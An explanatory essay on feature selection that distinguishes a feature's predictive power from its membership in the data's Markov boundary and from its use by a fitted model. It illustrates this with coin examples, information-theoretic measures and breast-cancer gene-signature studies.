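# Predictive features and the core variables behind a model's decision

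## Three questions about a feature

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called *features* or variables, and estimates something unknown, called the *target*. A bank's credit model, for example, takes a cardholder's age, education and repayment history and estimates whether that person will default. Engineers fit a model by adjusting it on past cases whose outcomes they know, which produces a *fitted model*, a fixed rule that turns feature values into an output. People who want to explain such a model often list the features that best predict the target, but an accurate list can still omit the features that determine the target or the ones the model uses.

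A small example shows this. A, B and C are independent fair coins, each landing on 0 or 1. The target Y is their majority, so Y is 1 if at least two coins show 1, and 0 otherwise. A fourth feature, Z, equals Y except when a random error flips it, which happens with probability 0.1, independently of the coins.

Z is the best single predictor of Y among the four features. Guessing that Y equals Z is right 90% of the time, while guessing that Y equals any one of the coins A, B or C is right only 75% of the time, because in a quarter of all tosses the other two coins both differ from that coin and form the majority. But someone who has seen all three coins doesn't need Z, because they can count the ones and know Y for certain, even when Z is wrong.

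So there are at least three things a person might be asking about a feature:

1. How well does it predict the target when the other features are left out of account? This is its *predictive relevance*, and Z has the most.
2. Which smallest set of features holds all the information about the target? This is the *data core*, and here it consists of A, B and C. Once all three are known Z adds nothing, and an observer who swaps one of the coins for Z will sometimes get Y wrong.
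3. Which features does this fitted model depend on? These form the *model core*, the features whose values can change the model's output.

Predictive relevance and the data core are properties of the process that generates the data, so they do not depend on any model. The model core is a property of a particular model. Suppose two engineers work from the same long table of tosses. One builds a rule that counts the ones among A, B and C. The other builds a rule that outputs Z and ignores the coins. The first rule is 100% accurate, while the second is 90% accurate and its model core is Z alone. An outsider could not tell from the table which of the two rules is running.

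This has also caused trouble in medical imaging. *InfoGram and admissible machine learning* (Mukhopadhyay, 2022) recounts a case from Mount Sinai in New York, where a neural network for reading X-rays was more than 90% accurate on the hospital's own images but did poorly on images from elsewhere. Researchers later found that the network's output depended partly on how common pneumonia was at each institution. Prevalence does predict pneumonia in pooled data, so a study of the data alone would have listed it as a predictor, but somebody had to examine the network to establish whether it relied on prevalence.

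### Independence, with and without prior knowledge

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. A and B are independent, but A and Y are not, because learning that A is 1 raises the probability that Y is 1 from 0.5 to 0.75.

Conditional independence is the same idea for an observer who already knows something. Y and X are conditionally independent given S if, for every combination of values that can occur,

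P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | S).

X and Y are conditionally independent given S when someone who already knows S learns nothing more about Y from X. S can be a single feature or a collection of them. In the coin example, Y and Z are conditionally independent given A, B and C together.

Y and Z are not conditionally independent given A alone. An observer who has seen only that A = 1 puts the probability of Y = 1 at 0.75. If the observer then learns that Z = 1, the probability rises to (0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), or about 0.96. If Z = 0, it falls to 0.25, so Z is still very useful to this observer. A *redundant* feature, one that adds no information about the target, is therefore always redundant given a particular set of other features, and it's worth asking which set whenever a feature is called redundant.

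Prior knowledge can also create a dependence. A and B are independent coins, but an observer who knows that Y = 1 and then sees A = 0 can conclude that B = 1.

### Entropy and mutual information

Conditional independence either holds or fails. To say *how much* an observer learns from a feature, one first needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, arrived at it by setting out three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, more outcomes should mean more uncertainty. And if someone splits a choice into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the later choice counting in proportion to how often it comes up. Shannon proved that only one formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit:

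H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. (Shannon did not lean on the proof very heavily, and wrote that the real justification of the definition would lie in its implications.) With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The majority Y is 1 in half of all cases, by symmetry, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

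How much of that bit is left for someone who has seen Z? Whichever value Z shows, Y is the same with probability 0.9 and different with probability 0.1. The remaining entropy is that of a two-way outcome with those odds:

H(0.1) = −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9)

= 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152

= 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

Most of the total comes from the rare error. An observer of Z guesses right nine times in ten, yet almost half of the original uncertainty remains, which may be more than readers expect.

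The *conditional entropy* H(Y | Z) is the entropy of Y that remains after observing Z, averaged over the values Z can take. Shannon showed that this average is never larger than the original entropy of Y, although a particular value of Z can leave someone less sure of Y than before.

*Mutual information* is the size of the reduction:

MI(Y, X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

For Z this comes to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. MacKay (2003) gets the same number, about 0.53, for the capacity of a faulty disk drive that flips each stored bit with probability 0.1, just as the random error flips Z. With suitable coding, the drive can reliably store slightly more than half a bit of data for every bit written to it.

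The last tool combines mutual information with prior knowledge. *Conditional mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty for an observer who already knows S:

MI(Y, X | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, X).

It is zero exactly when Y and X are conditionally independent given S, so it turns the yes-or-no notion into a quantity. For Z, given the three coins, both terms on the right are zero because the coins already determine Y. Z therefore provides 0 bits about Y to an observer who has seen the coins, compared with 0.531 bits to one who knows nothing. When S contains all the other features, the quantity is the *net-predictive information* of X, which is the information about Y that no other feature can supply.

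Prior knowledge can increase the information a feature gives about the target as well as reduce it. Mukhopadhyay gives an example with two fair coins, X and S, in which the target equals X when S is 0 and the opposite of X when S is 1. X alone gives no information about the target, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X. But X gives one bit to somebody who already knows S. Ranking features by mutual information with the target would put X at the bottom.

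These probabilities can be calculated exactly for coins, but an analyst has to estimate them from real data, and a true zero will usually come out as a small nonzero number. Mukhopadhyay repeatedly drew 500 cases from the coin example and got an average estimate of 0.994 bits, where the true value was 1. When Mukhopadhyay replaced the target with an unrelated coin toss, which made the true value 0, the average estimate was 0.0022 bits.

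Real cases are harder to judge. In the same paper, Mukhopadhyay analyzed 150 breast cancer samples of three subtypes, each with measurements of 184 microRNAs, 200 messenger RNAs and 142 proteins. Given the microRNAs, the messenger RNAs added an estimated 0.013 bits and the proteins an estimated 0.019 bits, and neither figure was significantly different from zero (p = 0.356 and 0.235). Mukhopadhyay concludes that neither adds anything substantial beyond the microRNAs. That seems fair, although with 150 samples and several hundred measurements a test could easily miss a modest contribution. Messenger RNA might still predict the subtype very well by itself, as Z does for the majority, because these figures only measure what it adds to the microRNAs.

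### "Predictive features" and "core features"

The wording of the contrast between predictive features and core features comes from this same paper, which Mukhopadhyay (2021) posted as a preprint in August 2021 and the journal *Machine Learning* published in January 2022. The idea is older, and the data core is also called the *Markov boundary*, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1988. Mukhopadhyay calls a feature like Z, which is highly predictive because of its association with core features, an *imitator*, and proposes a diagram, the infogram, for telling imitators and core features apart. Mukhopadhyay warns that finding the core set of features is "a much more difficult undertaking than merely selecting the most predictive ones".

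The paper is less careful to distinguish claims about the data from claims about a model. It says the infogram helps discover the variables that are "driving the outcome", which is about the data, but elsewhere it refers to the "key drivers of the model". The documentation of the H2O machine-learning software, *Admissible Machine Learning*, combines the two in one sentence, describing the core variables as both "decision-making" and "driving the response". Decisions come from a model and the response is the target, so a reader can't tell which of the two is meant.

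"Driving" also suggests a cause, but the definitions above don't establish one. If someone deletes the three coins from the table and leaves only Z and Y, the data core becomes Z, since it holds all the information in the remaining features. Z still has no influence on the majority, because it is a consequence of Y.

The phrase about the drivers of the model comes from an analysis of credit data that shows why the data and the model need separate names. The dataset covers 30,000 cardholders of a Taiwanese bank, with 23 features each, and the target is default. Mukhopadhyay fitted a small decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a short series of yes-or-no tests, and named two recent months' repayment status as its key drivers. This is easy to check because the tree has only four decision points, and anyone can read off which variables it tests. Its accuracy was 82.65%. In 2009,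 Yeh and Lien compared six methods on the same data and chose a neural network, which reached 83%. The two models are almost equally accurate and come from the same cardholders, so every fact about predictive relevance and the data core holds equally for both. Those facts don't show whether the neural network depends on the two repayment variables, on age and gender, or on some mixture of all 23 features.

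## Predictive relevance, and how the best predictors can be redundant

The usual way to find the most predictive features is to score each one separately and sort the scores. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, explain that analysts like this method because it needs only one score per feature, so it still works with tens of thousands of features, and because it is less likely than an elaborate search to mistake noise for a pattern. But since each score ignores the other features, a redundant feature can rank first.

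### Two ways to score a single feature

One score is accuracy, which is how often the best rule using only that feature is right. For a numerical feature, the rule can be a threshold, such as predicting default for everyone with more than two missed payments. In the majority example, Z has the highest accuracy at 90%, compared with 75% for each coin.

The other common score is mutual information with the target. For coin A, the majority Y agrees with whichever face A shows with probability 0.75. The entropy that remains is

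H(0.25) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits,

so A provides 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about Y. B and C provide the same amount, by symmetry. That is well short of Z's 0.531 bits, so both scores put the redundant feature first.

The same arithmetic works for groups of features:

| Features known | Accuracy | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.189 bits |
| A and B | 75% | 0.500 bits |
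| A, B and C | 100% | 1.000 bits |
| Z | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| Z and A | 90% | 0.601 bits |
| Z, A and B | 95% | 0.766 bits |

An analyst who ranks the four features and keeps the top three gets Z and two coins, which predict with 95% accuracy. Dropping the top-ranked feature and keeping the other three gives 100% accuracy.

The table also shows that the two scores measure different things. Accuracy only improves when new information leads to a better guess, and a second coin doesn't provide one. When A and B agree, the observer would have made the same guess from A alone, and when they differ, either value of Y is equally likely. But the information rises from 0.189 to 0.5 bits, because half the time the observer now knows Y for certain.

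Each score also has practical problems. Accuracy can't rank features that all separate the classes perfectly, which sometimes happens when there are thousands of features. Mutual information requires estimating probabilities. As Guyon and Elisseeff point out, a feature with four values and a target with three classes already require 12 joint frequencies, and continuous measurements are harder still, because the analyst has to bin them or approximate their densities.

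### Duplicates and exclusive-or

Z is a noisy copy of the target. An exact duplicate of another feature causes a different problem. Suppose the table has a second column that repeats Z, perhaps the same measurement in another unit. Both columns score 0.531 bits and share first place, although anyone who has one of them gains nothing from the other. A hundred such columns would fill the first hundred places with a single fact. (If the duplicate is of coin A instead, either copy can serve in the data core, so the smallest set is no longer unique.)

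Unlike an exact duplicate of Z, a second noisy copy of Y can add information. Let Z₂ also equal Y with a 10% error rate, but with errors independent of those in Z. The two copies agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong only once in 82 cases. Together they provide 0.742 bits about Y, compared with 0.531 for one copy. Z₂ therefore adds information for someone who has only Z, though both copies are redundant for someone who has the coins.

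A ranking can also put essential features last. In Mukhopadhyay's example of two coins, X gives no information about the target until S is known. The target is the *exclusive-or* function, which is 1 exactly when the two coins differ. Guyon and Elisseeff draw it as four clumps of points at the corners of a square, with each class occupying two opposite corners. Along either axis alone, the classes overlap completely.

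Scoring pairs of features wouldn't solve this in general, because the same construction works for any number of coins if the target is whether the count of ones is odd. With ten coins, seeing nine of them still doesn't help predict the target. Analysts with thousands of features often discard the low scorers before fitting a model, which in this case would remove every feature that determines the target.

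### When correlated features are not redundant

Some analysts try to avoid redundancy by keeping only one feature from each correlated group. Guyon and Elisseeff built several examples showing when this goes wrong. In the simplest, each case is a point with two coordinates, and the target is which of two classes the point belongs to. The classes are centered at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and within each class, each coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

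Either coordinate alone separates the classes with an error rate of about 16%. Averaging the two lowers the error rate to about 8%, even though they look redundant because they have the same distribution and are both high in one class and low in the other. Their scatter is independent, so averaging cancels some of the noise. The class centers stay 2 units apart while the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2.

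Guyon and Elisseeff then changed how the coordinates vary together within each class, leaving each coordinate's own distribution the same. If the clouds of points stretch along the line between the two centers, the coordinates rise and fall together. Adding a second coordinate then barely helps separate the classes, and doesn't help at all if the correlation is perfect. If the clouds stretch across that line, one coordinate tends to be high when the other is low. This negative correlation is also strong, but the two coordinates together separate the classes almost perfectly.

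Each coordinate's own distribution is the same in all three versions, so every single-feature score is the same too. But the error rate with both coordinates ranges from about 16% to nearly zero. Whether the second coordinate is redundant depends on how the correlation lines up with the difference between the classes, so neither the individual scores nor the strength of the correlation is enough to establish it.

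In another of their examples, one coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it is useless by itself, but it improves the separation when combined with the other. Measurement noise can produce this effect. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, simulate a case from earlier literature in which one sensor records a signal mixed with a disturbance and a second sensor records only the disturbance. The target depends on the signal. The second sensor gives no information about the target by itself, but it lets the analyst correct the first. In practice, when the heartbeat contaminates a recording of brain activity, a separate recording of the heart helps even though it is unrelated to the target.

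### Unique, shared and synergistic information

Conditional mutual information doesn't distinguish between information that only one feature holds and information that appears only when an observer combines two features, as in exclusive-or. Williams and Beer proposed a way to separate the two in 2010, called *partial information decomposition*. It splits what two features X₁ and X₂ jointly provide about a target into four parts, none of them negative:

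- U₁, the *unique* information that only X₁ provides
- U₂, the unique information that only X₂ provides
- R, the *shared* or redundant information that either of them provides
- S, the *synergistic* information that is available only from both together

The familiar quantities are sums of these parts:

MI(Y, {X₁, X₂}) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

MI(Y, X₁) = U₁ + R

MI(Y, X₂) = U₂ + R

MI(Y, X₁ | X₂) = U₁ + S

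In some cases these equations determine every term. If Z is one feature and the three coins together are the other, Z adds nothing once the coins are known, so its unique information and the synergy must both be zero. All 0.531 bits Z provides are therefore shared with the coins, and the remaining 0.469 bits are unique to the coins. For exclusive-or, neither coin gives any information alone, so the whole bit is synergy.

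The equations usually can't determine all four unknown parts, because the last equation follows from the other three, so analysts need one more definition. Wollstadt and colleagues use a definition of unique information that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014. It assumes that the unique information of X₁ should depend only on how each feature by itself relates to the target. The unique information is therefore the smallest amount of information about the target that X₁ adds to X₂ across all joint distributions that preserve those two relationships.

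Coins A and B each agree with Y 75% of the time. In one joint distribution that preserves this, A and B always show the same face, so A adds nothing to B. The smallest value is therefore 0, and neither coin has unique information. This gives R = 0.189 bits and S = 0.5 − 0.189 = 0.311 bits. Although the coins are independent, they share information about the majority, since each gives an observer the same odds. Researchers have proposed several competing definitions that disagree in other cases, so the individual parts are less firmly established than the sums.

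Wollstadt and colleagues then define the relevance of a candidate feature, given the features already selected, as its unique information (U) plus its synergy with them (S). Its redundancy is the shared information (R). Because U + S equals the conditional mutual information, this relevance is the same whichever of the competing definitions one adopts. Predictive relevance is instead U + R, so it includes the shared information and leaves out the synergy.

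Their selection procedure starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one with the highest conditional mutual information, until no remaining feature makes a statistically significant contribution. It then removes any selected feature that adds nothing to the rest. In the majority example with exact probabilities, Z would enter first with 0.531 bits, and the three coins would then add 0.070, 0.164 and 0.234 bits. Z adds nothing once all three coins are included, so the last step would remove it.

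Exclusive-or would defeat the same procedure. No single feature is significant at the start, so it would stop with an empty set.

One of the paper's simulated models has nine input series. Four add up and three multiply together to produce the target, and the last two are noisy mixtures of the first four. Selection by conditional mutual information found 99.6% of the true inputs with a false-positive rate of 3.0%, while selection by plain mutual information found 54.7% with a false-positive rate of 7.5%. However, the two redundant series were individually the least informative of the nine, so the simulation didn't test a case like Z, where the redundant feature is the best single predictor.

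Wollstadt and colleagues also tested both methods on three standard formulas that the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 1991, adding irrelevant features to each. On one formula, conditional mutual information recovered every true feature in every run, compared with 81% for plain mutual information. On another, it recovered 50.5%, compared with 56.8% for plain mutual information, although the two features it reliably selected gave better predictions than any other subset. On the remaining formula, both methods recovered less than 4% because the information was almost entirely synergistic, so neither could start selecting features. The paper's discussion calls conditional mutual information preferable "in almost all cases", but its results section reports no clear advantage for either criterion across the three formulas.

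A full decomposition also becomes unmanageable quickly. Two features give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579. Wollstadt and colleagues avoid this by treating the features already selected as a single feature, which keeps the number of parts at 4.

### Breast-cancer gene signatures

Cancer researchers have ranked genes by how well they predict patient outcomes, and people have drawn wrong conclusions from these rankings. Laboratories can measure the activity, or *expression*, of thousands of genes in a tumor sample. A *gene signature* is a list of genes whose expression predicts something, such as how long a patient will live. In 2002 van 't Veer and colleagues ranked genes by their correlation with outcome in 78 breast cancer patients, and used the top 70 to predict which patients would soon develop metastases. The signature later predicted outcomes in a set of 295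 tumors as well.

Other groups published signatures that also worked, but their gene lists barely overlapped. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared 17, and another pair of lists shared only 2. The groups had used different patients, equipment and methods, which might have explained the disagreement. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those differences by using only the 2002 data and method. The data covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes, and the task was to predict whether a patient stayed free of metastases for more than five years.

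They ranked the genes on the original training patients and built one classifier from the top 70 genes, another from genes 71 to 140, and so on down the list. Seven of the lower groups predicted outcome as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. To check that this did not depend on the original split, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 random divisions into 77 training patients and 19 test patients. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower group matched or beat the top 70. An equal number of errors on 19 patients is weak evidence that two lists are equally good, and all 1,000 divisions draw on the same 96 people, but the result recurs too often for the top 70 to be the only genes that predict outcome this well.

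The ranking was also unstable. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew two groups of 77 from the 96 patients, the groups' top-70 lists shared 33.7 genes on average, even though the groups had at least 58 patients in common. When they drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent studies, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Some 1,234 genes had a detectable correlation with outcome, and the strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. The random error in each correlation was about 0.1, which was enough to change the order.

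Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight datasets to get 1,372 samples. Even signatures from separate groups of 600 samples shared only 16.56% of their genes on average. Yet signatures from only 300 samples predicted the same outcome 94.61% of the time. So two signatures can make nearly the same predictions from mostly different genes, as one would expect if many genes provide the same information.

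Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, suggested what that information might be. They questioned a common argument in oncology. A laboratory finds genes that mark some process in mice or cell cultures, shows that the expression of those genes predicts patients' survival, and concludes that the process matters in human cancer. Venet and colleagues compare this to finding that people live longer in countries with more televisions per household. National wealth leads to both, so the correlation is no reason to think that televisions improve health.

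They first tested three gene signatures with no plausible connection to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice. For each signature, they computed the single weighted combination of its genes that varied most among patients, split the patients at the median, and compared the survival of the two halves. All three signatures were significantly associated with survival in a Dutch cohort of 295 patients.

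Next they compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random lists of the same number of genes. A signature passed if it did better than at least 95% of the random lists. Twenty-eight of the 47 failed, and 11 did worse than the median random list. Random lists of more than 100 genes were significant predictors over 90% of the time. Even a single random gene had a 26% chance of reaching p < 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if genes had no connection with outcome.

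Venet and colleagues suspected *proliferation*, the rate at which tumor cells divide, which doctors have long used to predict the course of breast cancer. They built a proliferation index from 131 genes whose expression rises and falls with PCNA, a protein that helps cells copy DNA. They chose these genes using data from healthy tissue, so cancer outcomes did not influence the choice. In the Dutch cohort, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with the index, so a random list of genes is likely to include many of them.

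They then subtracted from each gene's expression the part that a straight-line fit to the index predicted. Most of the published signatures lost most of their association with survival, but a few remained strong predictors. As a control, they shuffled the index values among patients and repeated the adjustment, and the associations did not change. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the influence of proliferation, because many other genes also correlate with it.

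This adjustment is a rough version of conditioning on a known feature. It shows that most of the signatures added little to the proliferation index, much as Z adds nothing to the coins. It doesn't show that proliferation causes the outcome, and Venet and colleagues insist on this point. Other evidence supports the breadth of the signal. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Wirapati and colleagues, 2008) had found 524 genes associated with survival under a strict statistical correction, and 71% of them were strongly coexpressed with proliferation.

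*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013), which defends another prognostic signature, objects to the random-signature result. It points out that the three unrelated signatures had only modest effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on one cohort. It also argues that a real signature specifies a direction, with high expression meaning a worse prognosis. It estimates that this requirement would halve the number of chance associations, or cut it to a quarter for signatures that contain both upregulated and downregulated genes.

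These points about the three signatures are reasonable, but they only slightly weaken the main result. Venet and colleagues had already repeated the comparison with random lists on a second cohort of about 380 patients, where only 29% of the published signatures passed, compared with 40% in the Dutch cohort. As for direction, they had also generated 1,890 random lists matching the sizes of signatures in a public database, and 77% of those lists were significant. A quarter of 77% is about 19%, still far above 5%. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) later generated 48,000 random lists from the Dutch data and supported the original finding about ordinary p-values.

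Later evidence supports the finding more strongly than it supports proliferation as the explanation. In *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, Shimoni (2018) tested 5,000 random lists of 64 genes on each of 34 cancer datasets. In 17 datasets, random lists predicted survival more often than expected by chance. Adjusting for proliferation reduced this to chance level in only two of the 17, liver and pancreatic cancer. In the breast cancer data, the share of random lists that significantly predicted survival fell from 21% to 14%.

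Shimoni suggests that many datasets mix several subtypes of a cancer. If subtypes differ in the expression of many genes and also in survival, almost any list of genes will separate them and so predict survival. The largest effect came from a dataset that combined two kinds of brain tumor, where 99% of random lists were significant before the adjustment and 88% after it. Proliferation is apparently not the only signal that can make thousands of genes predictive at once.

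Doctors can still use the signatures, because any of several interchangeable gene lists can give an accurate prognosis. Problems arise when researchers treat one list as a guide to what drives the disease. Ein-Dor and colleagues advised against choosing drug targets from the top 70 genes, and recommended searching the much longer list of genes related to survival.

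## The smallest set that holds all the information

In the breast cancer data, hundreds of genes could replace one another. Researchers therefore need to distinguish features that have substitutes from those that don't. Kohavi and John (1997) drew this distinction in *Wrappers for feature subset selection* after finding that earlier definitions of a relevant feature gave odd results on a small puzzle.

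### Strong and weak relevance

The puzzle has five features, X₁ to X₅, each either 0 or 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ the opposite of X₃. That leaves eight possible cases, all equally likely. The target is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, so it is 1 when they differ.

A sensible definition should treat X₁ as indispensable. An observer also needs either X₂ or X₄, but not both, because each reveals the other. X₃ and X₅ have nothing to do with the target. Kohavi and John applied four definitions to the puzzle:

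| A feature is relevant if... | Relevant features |
|---|---|
| it appears in every logical formula for the target | X₁ |
| knowing it alone changes the probabilities of the target | none |
| knowing it changes the joint probabilities of the target and the other features | all five |
| knowing it changes the probabilities of the target for someone who already knows all the other features | X₁ |

None of these definitions gives the sensible answer. Looking at features one at a time misses all the relevant ones, as it always does with exclusive-or. Using joint probabilities is too broad, since X₃ qualifies only because it reveals X₅. The two definitions that pick out X₁ group X₂ and X₄ with the useless X₃ and X₅, because when either X₂ or X₄ is known, the other adds nothing.

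Kohavi and John concluded that relevance needs two grades. A feature X is *strongly relevant* if, for some combination of values that can occur,

P(Y | X, all other features) ≠ P(Y | all other features).

A feature is *weakly relevant* if it isn't strongly relevant but learning it changes the probabilities of Y for someone who already knows some (possibly empty) subset of the other features. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant. In the puzzle, these definitions correctly classify X₁ as strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ as weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ as irrelevant.

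The names can mislead, because "weakly relevant" means that other features can replace a feature, even if it predicts the target well. In the majority example, the three coins are strongly relevant and Z is weakly relevant, although Z predicts the target better than any single coin.

Kohavi and John admit that features which are exact opposites are unlikely to occur naturally, but analysts often create something similar when they prepare data. For a model that takes only numbers, an analyst might turn a feature with four possible colors into four yes-or-no columns, one per color. Any three of the columns determine the fourth, so none of the four is strongly relevant, no matter how much the target depends on color.

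### Net information and the Markov boundary

The net-predictive information of a feature Xⱼ, MI(Y, Xⱼ | all other features), measures strong relevance in bits. It is above zero exactly when Xⱼ is strongly relevant.

To calculate it for coin A, consider an observer who knows B, C and Z. Half the time B and C agree, so the observer already knows the majority. The other half of the time A decides the majority, and the observer has only Z to go on. Z is wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Learning A removes all of it, so

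MI(Y, A | B, C, Z) = 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.234 bits.

B and C have the same value by symmetry, and Z has 0 bits.

These numbers are not shares of a total, since the three coins together provide 1 bit but their net values add up to only 0.703. Z adds no information beyond what the coins provide, but deleting it from the table would more than double each coin's net value, to 0.5 bits.

A set of features M is a *Markov boundary* of Y if Y is independent of all the remaining features given M, and removing any member of M would break that independence. A set that meets the first condition is a *Markov blanket*, even if it has surplus members. In the majority example, {A, B, C, Z} is a Markov blanket and {A, B, C} is a Markov boundary, so the data core is {A, B, C}. "Smallest" here means that the set has no surplus members. It doesn't always mean the fewest features, as the example of an exact copy of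 Y will show.

The definition also refers to the true probabilities, so a small set that fits one table may not satisfy it. Kohavi and John give the example of medical records that include each patient's social security number. Every number is unique, so that column alone determines every diagnosis in the table. An algorithm that searches for the fewest columns sufficient to determine the diagnosis will pick it and discard the symptoms, and the resulting model would be useless for new patients.

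### Why measurement noise usually leaves one smallest set

*Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) showed that if the distribution is *strictly positive*, a fairly mild condition, the target has only one Markov boundary, which consists of exactly the strongly relevant features. An analyst could then in principle find the data core by checking the net information of each feature in turn.

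Strict positivity means that every combination of feature values can occur, however rarely. (Nilsson and colleagues also require that cases where both classes are equally likely have probability zero.) Strict positivity concerns only the features, so some combinations of features and target may still be impossible. In the majority example, three coins showing 1 can never go with a majority of 0. But all 16 combinations of A, B, C and Z can occur, since Z is sometimes wrong, so the theorem applies and {A, B, C} is the only data core.

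The proof rests on what Pearl called the *intersection property*. Under this property, if a group of features R adds nothing once a second group T is known, and T adds nothing once R is known, then R and T together add nothing, with any other known features held fixed throughout.

If R adds nothing to T, T adds nothing to R, and every combination of their values can occur, then R and T together carry no information about Y. We can get from any case to another that differs in both R and T in two steps. Changing R while keeping T fixed leaves the probability of Y the same, because R adds nothing to T. Changing T while keeping the new value of R fixed also leaves it the same, because T adds nothing to R. The probability of Y is therefore the same in every case.

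Suppose there were two different Markov boundaries. Let R be the features that only the first contains, and T the features that only the second contains. Each group adds no information to the boundary that lacks it. The intersection property then implies that neither group adds information to the features that the boundaries share. Each boundary would therefore contain unnecessary features, which contradicts the definition of a Markov boundary.

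The two-step argument fails for exact duplicates because its intermediate case, in which one copy changes and the other stays fixed, can't exist.

The proof does not need strict positivity. It only needs every possible case to be reachable from every other by a series of such changes, passing only through cases that can occur. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) works out the corresponding condition for continuous features, using connected regions.

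Nilsson and colleagues argue that real data nearly always satisfy strict positivity, because most data come from physical measurements. If measurement error follows a bell curve, any reading is possible whatever the true value, so two thermometers in the same room will eventually disagree. Likewise, a yes-or-no feature can take either value if a random error occasionally flips it.

This is reasonable for separate measurements, but not for columns calculated from other columns. The four color columns remain perfectly redundant even if the camera often misjudges the color, because they all contain the same mistake. Proportions have this problem too. If a table lists the share of each day that a person spends sleeping, working and doing everything else, any one share follows from the others, so every net value is zero. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate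 Hypotheses* (2025) deals with this by testing two shares at a time, because one missing share can be calculated from the rest but two can't.

Noise can also change which features belong to the core. Suppose someone recording the three coins misreads each one 5% of the time, independently, while Y remains the majority of the true coins. The three readings then provide 0.650 bits about Y instead of 1 bit, and Z adds another 0.153 bits. By the theorem, the noise guarantees that the recorded table has a unique data core, but that core now contains all four features, including Z, which was redundant without the noise. In most real data, then, a feature like Z will be only approximately redundant, and an analyst who wants a short core has to decide how small a contribution to ignore.

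### Exact copies and several smallest sets

Return to perfectly recorded coins, and let Z become a better and better copy of Y:

| Error rate of Z | Net information of each coin | Data core |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.234 bits | {A, B, C} |
| 1% | 0.040 bits | {A, B, C} |
| 0.1% | 0.006 bits | {A, B, C} |
| 0 | 0 bits | {A, B, C} or {Z} |

The core stays the same until Z predicts Y perfectly, when a second core appears. Knowing Z is then enough to know Y, so no coin adds information to the other three features. Z still adds no information to the three coins. All four net values are therefore zero, so no feature is strongly relevant.

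But the features still contain all the information about Y. {Z} is a Markov boundary because it determines Y. {A, B, C} is also a Markov boundary, because the three coins together determine Y and no two of them do. The two sets share no members, and the second is three times the size of the first. An analyst who kept only the features with positive net information would discard all four and have to guess Y.

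So having net information and belonging to a smallest sufficient set are different properties. *Causal Inference in Degenerate Systems* (Wang and Wang, 2017) proves that the features with net information are exactly those that appear in every Markov boundary, and that there is only one boundary if and only if those features are sufficient by themselves. A feature with positive net information therefore belongs to every data core, but a feature with zero net information may still belong to some.

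Features can also replace each other without being copies. In a simplified version of an example from *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010), two genes each have an activity level of 0, 1 or 2. Either both are at level 2 or neither is, but below level 2 they vary independently. If a disease depends only on whether the level is 2, both genes give the same information about it, even though one gene's exact level doesn't always reveal the other's. Strict positivity fails because one gene can't be at level 2 while the other is at 0. There is also no series of possible single-gene changes that leads from the cases where both genes are at level 2 to the cases where neither is.

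Statnikov and Aliferis also proved that the sets of genes that predict as well as possible with nothing redundant are exactly the Markov boundaries. The interchangeable lists in breast cancer research could therefore be different data cores of the same outcome, or they could look equivalent only because the samples were small. In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) argue that distributions with several boundaries are common, and describe a family of algorithms, TIE*, that can find every boundary. TIE* finds one boundary, deletes some of its members from the data, searches again, and keeps any new set that is equally informative. In an earlier test by Statnikov and Aliferis on simulated data, it found all 72 boundaries, even in a table of 1,000 variables.

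The evidence that real data often have several boundaries is less direct. Wang and Wang summarize a test that Statnikov and colleagues ran with nine algorithms on 13 datasets. Five of the algorithms found several boundaries in every dataset, while the most conservative found several in six. Only four datasets had several boundaries according to all nine algorithms. Even those four results could be wrong, because an algorithm counts two sets as equivalent when it detects no difference between them, and in a small sample it will miss many real differences.

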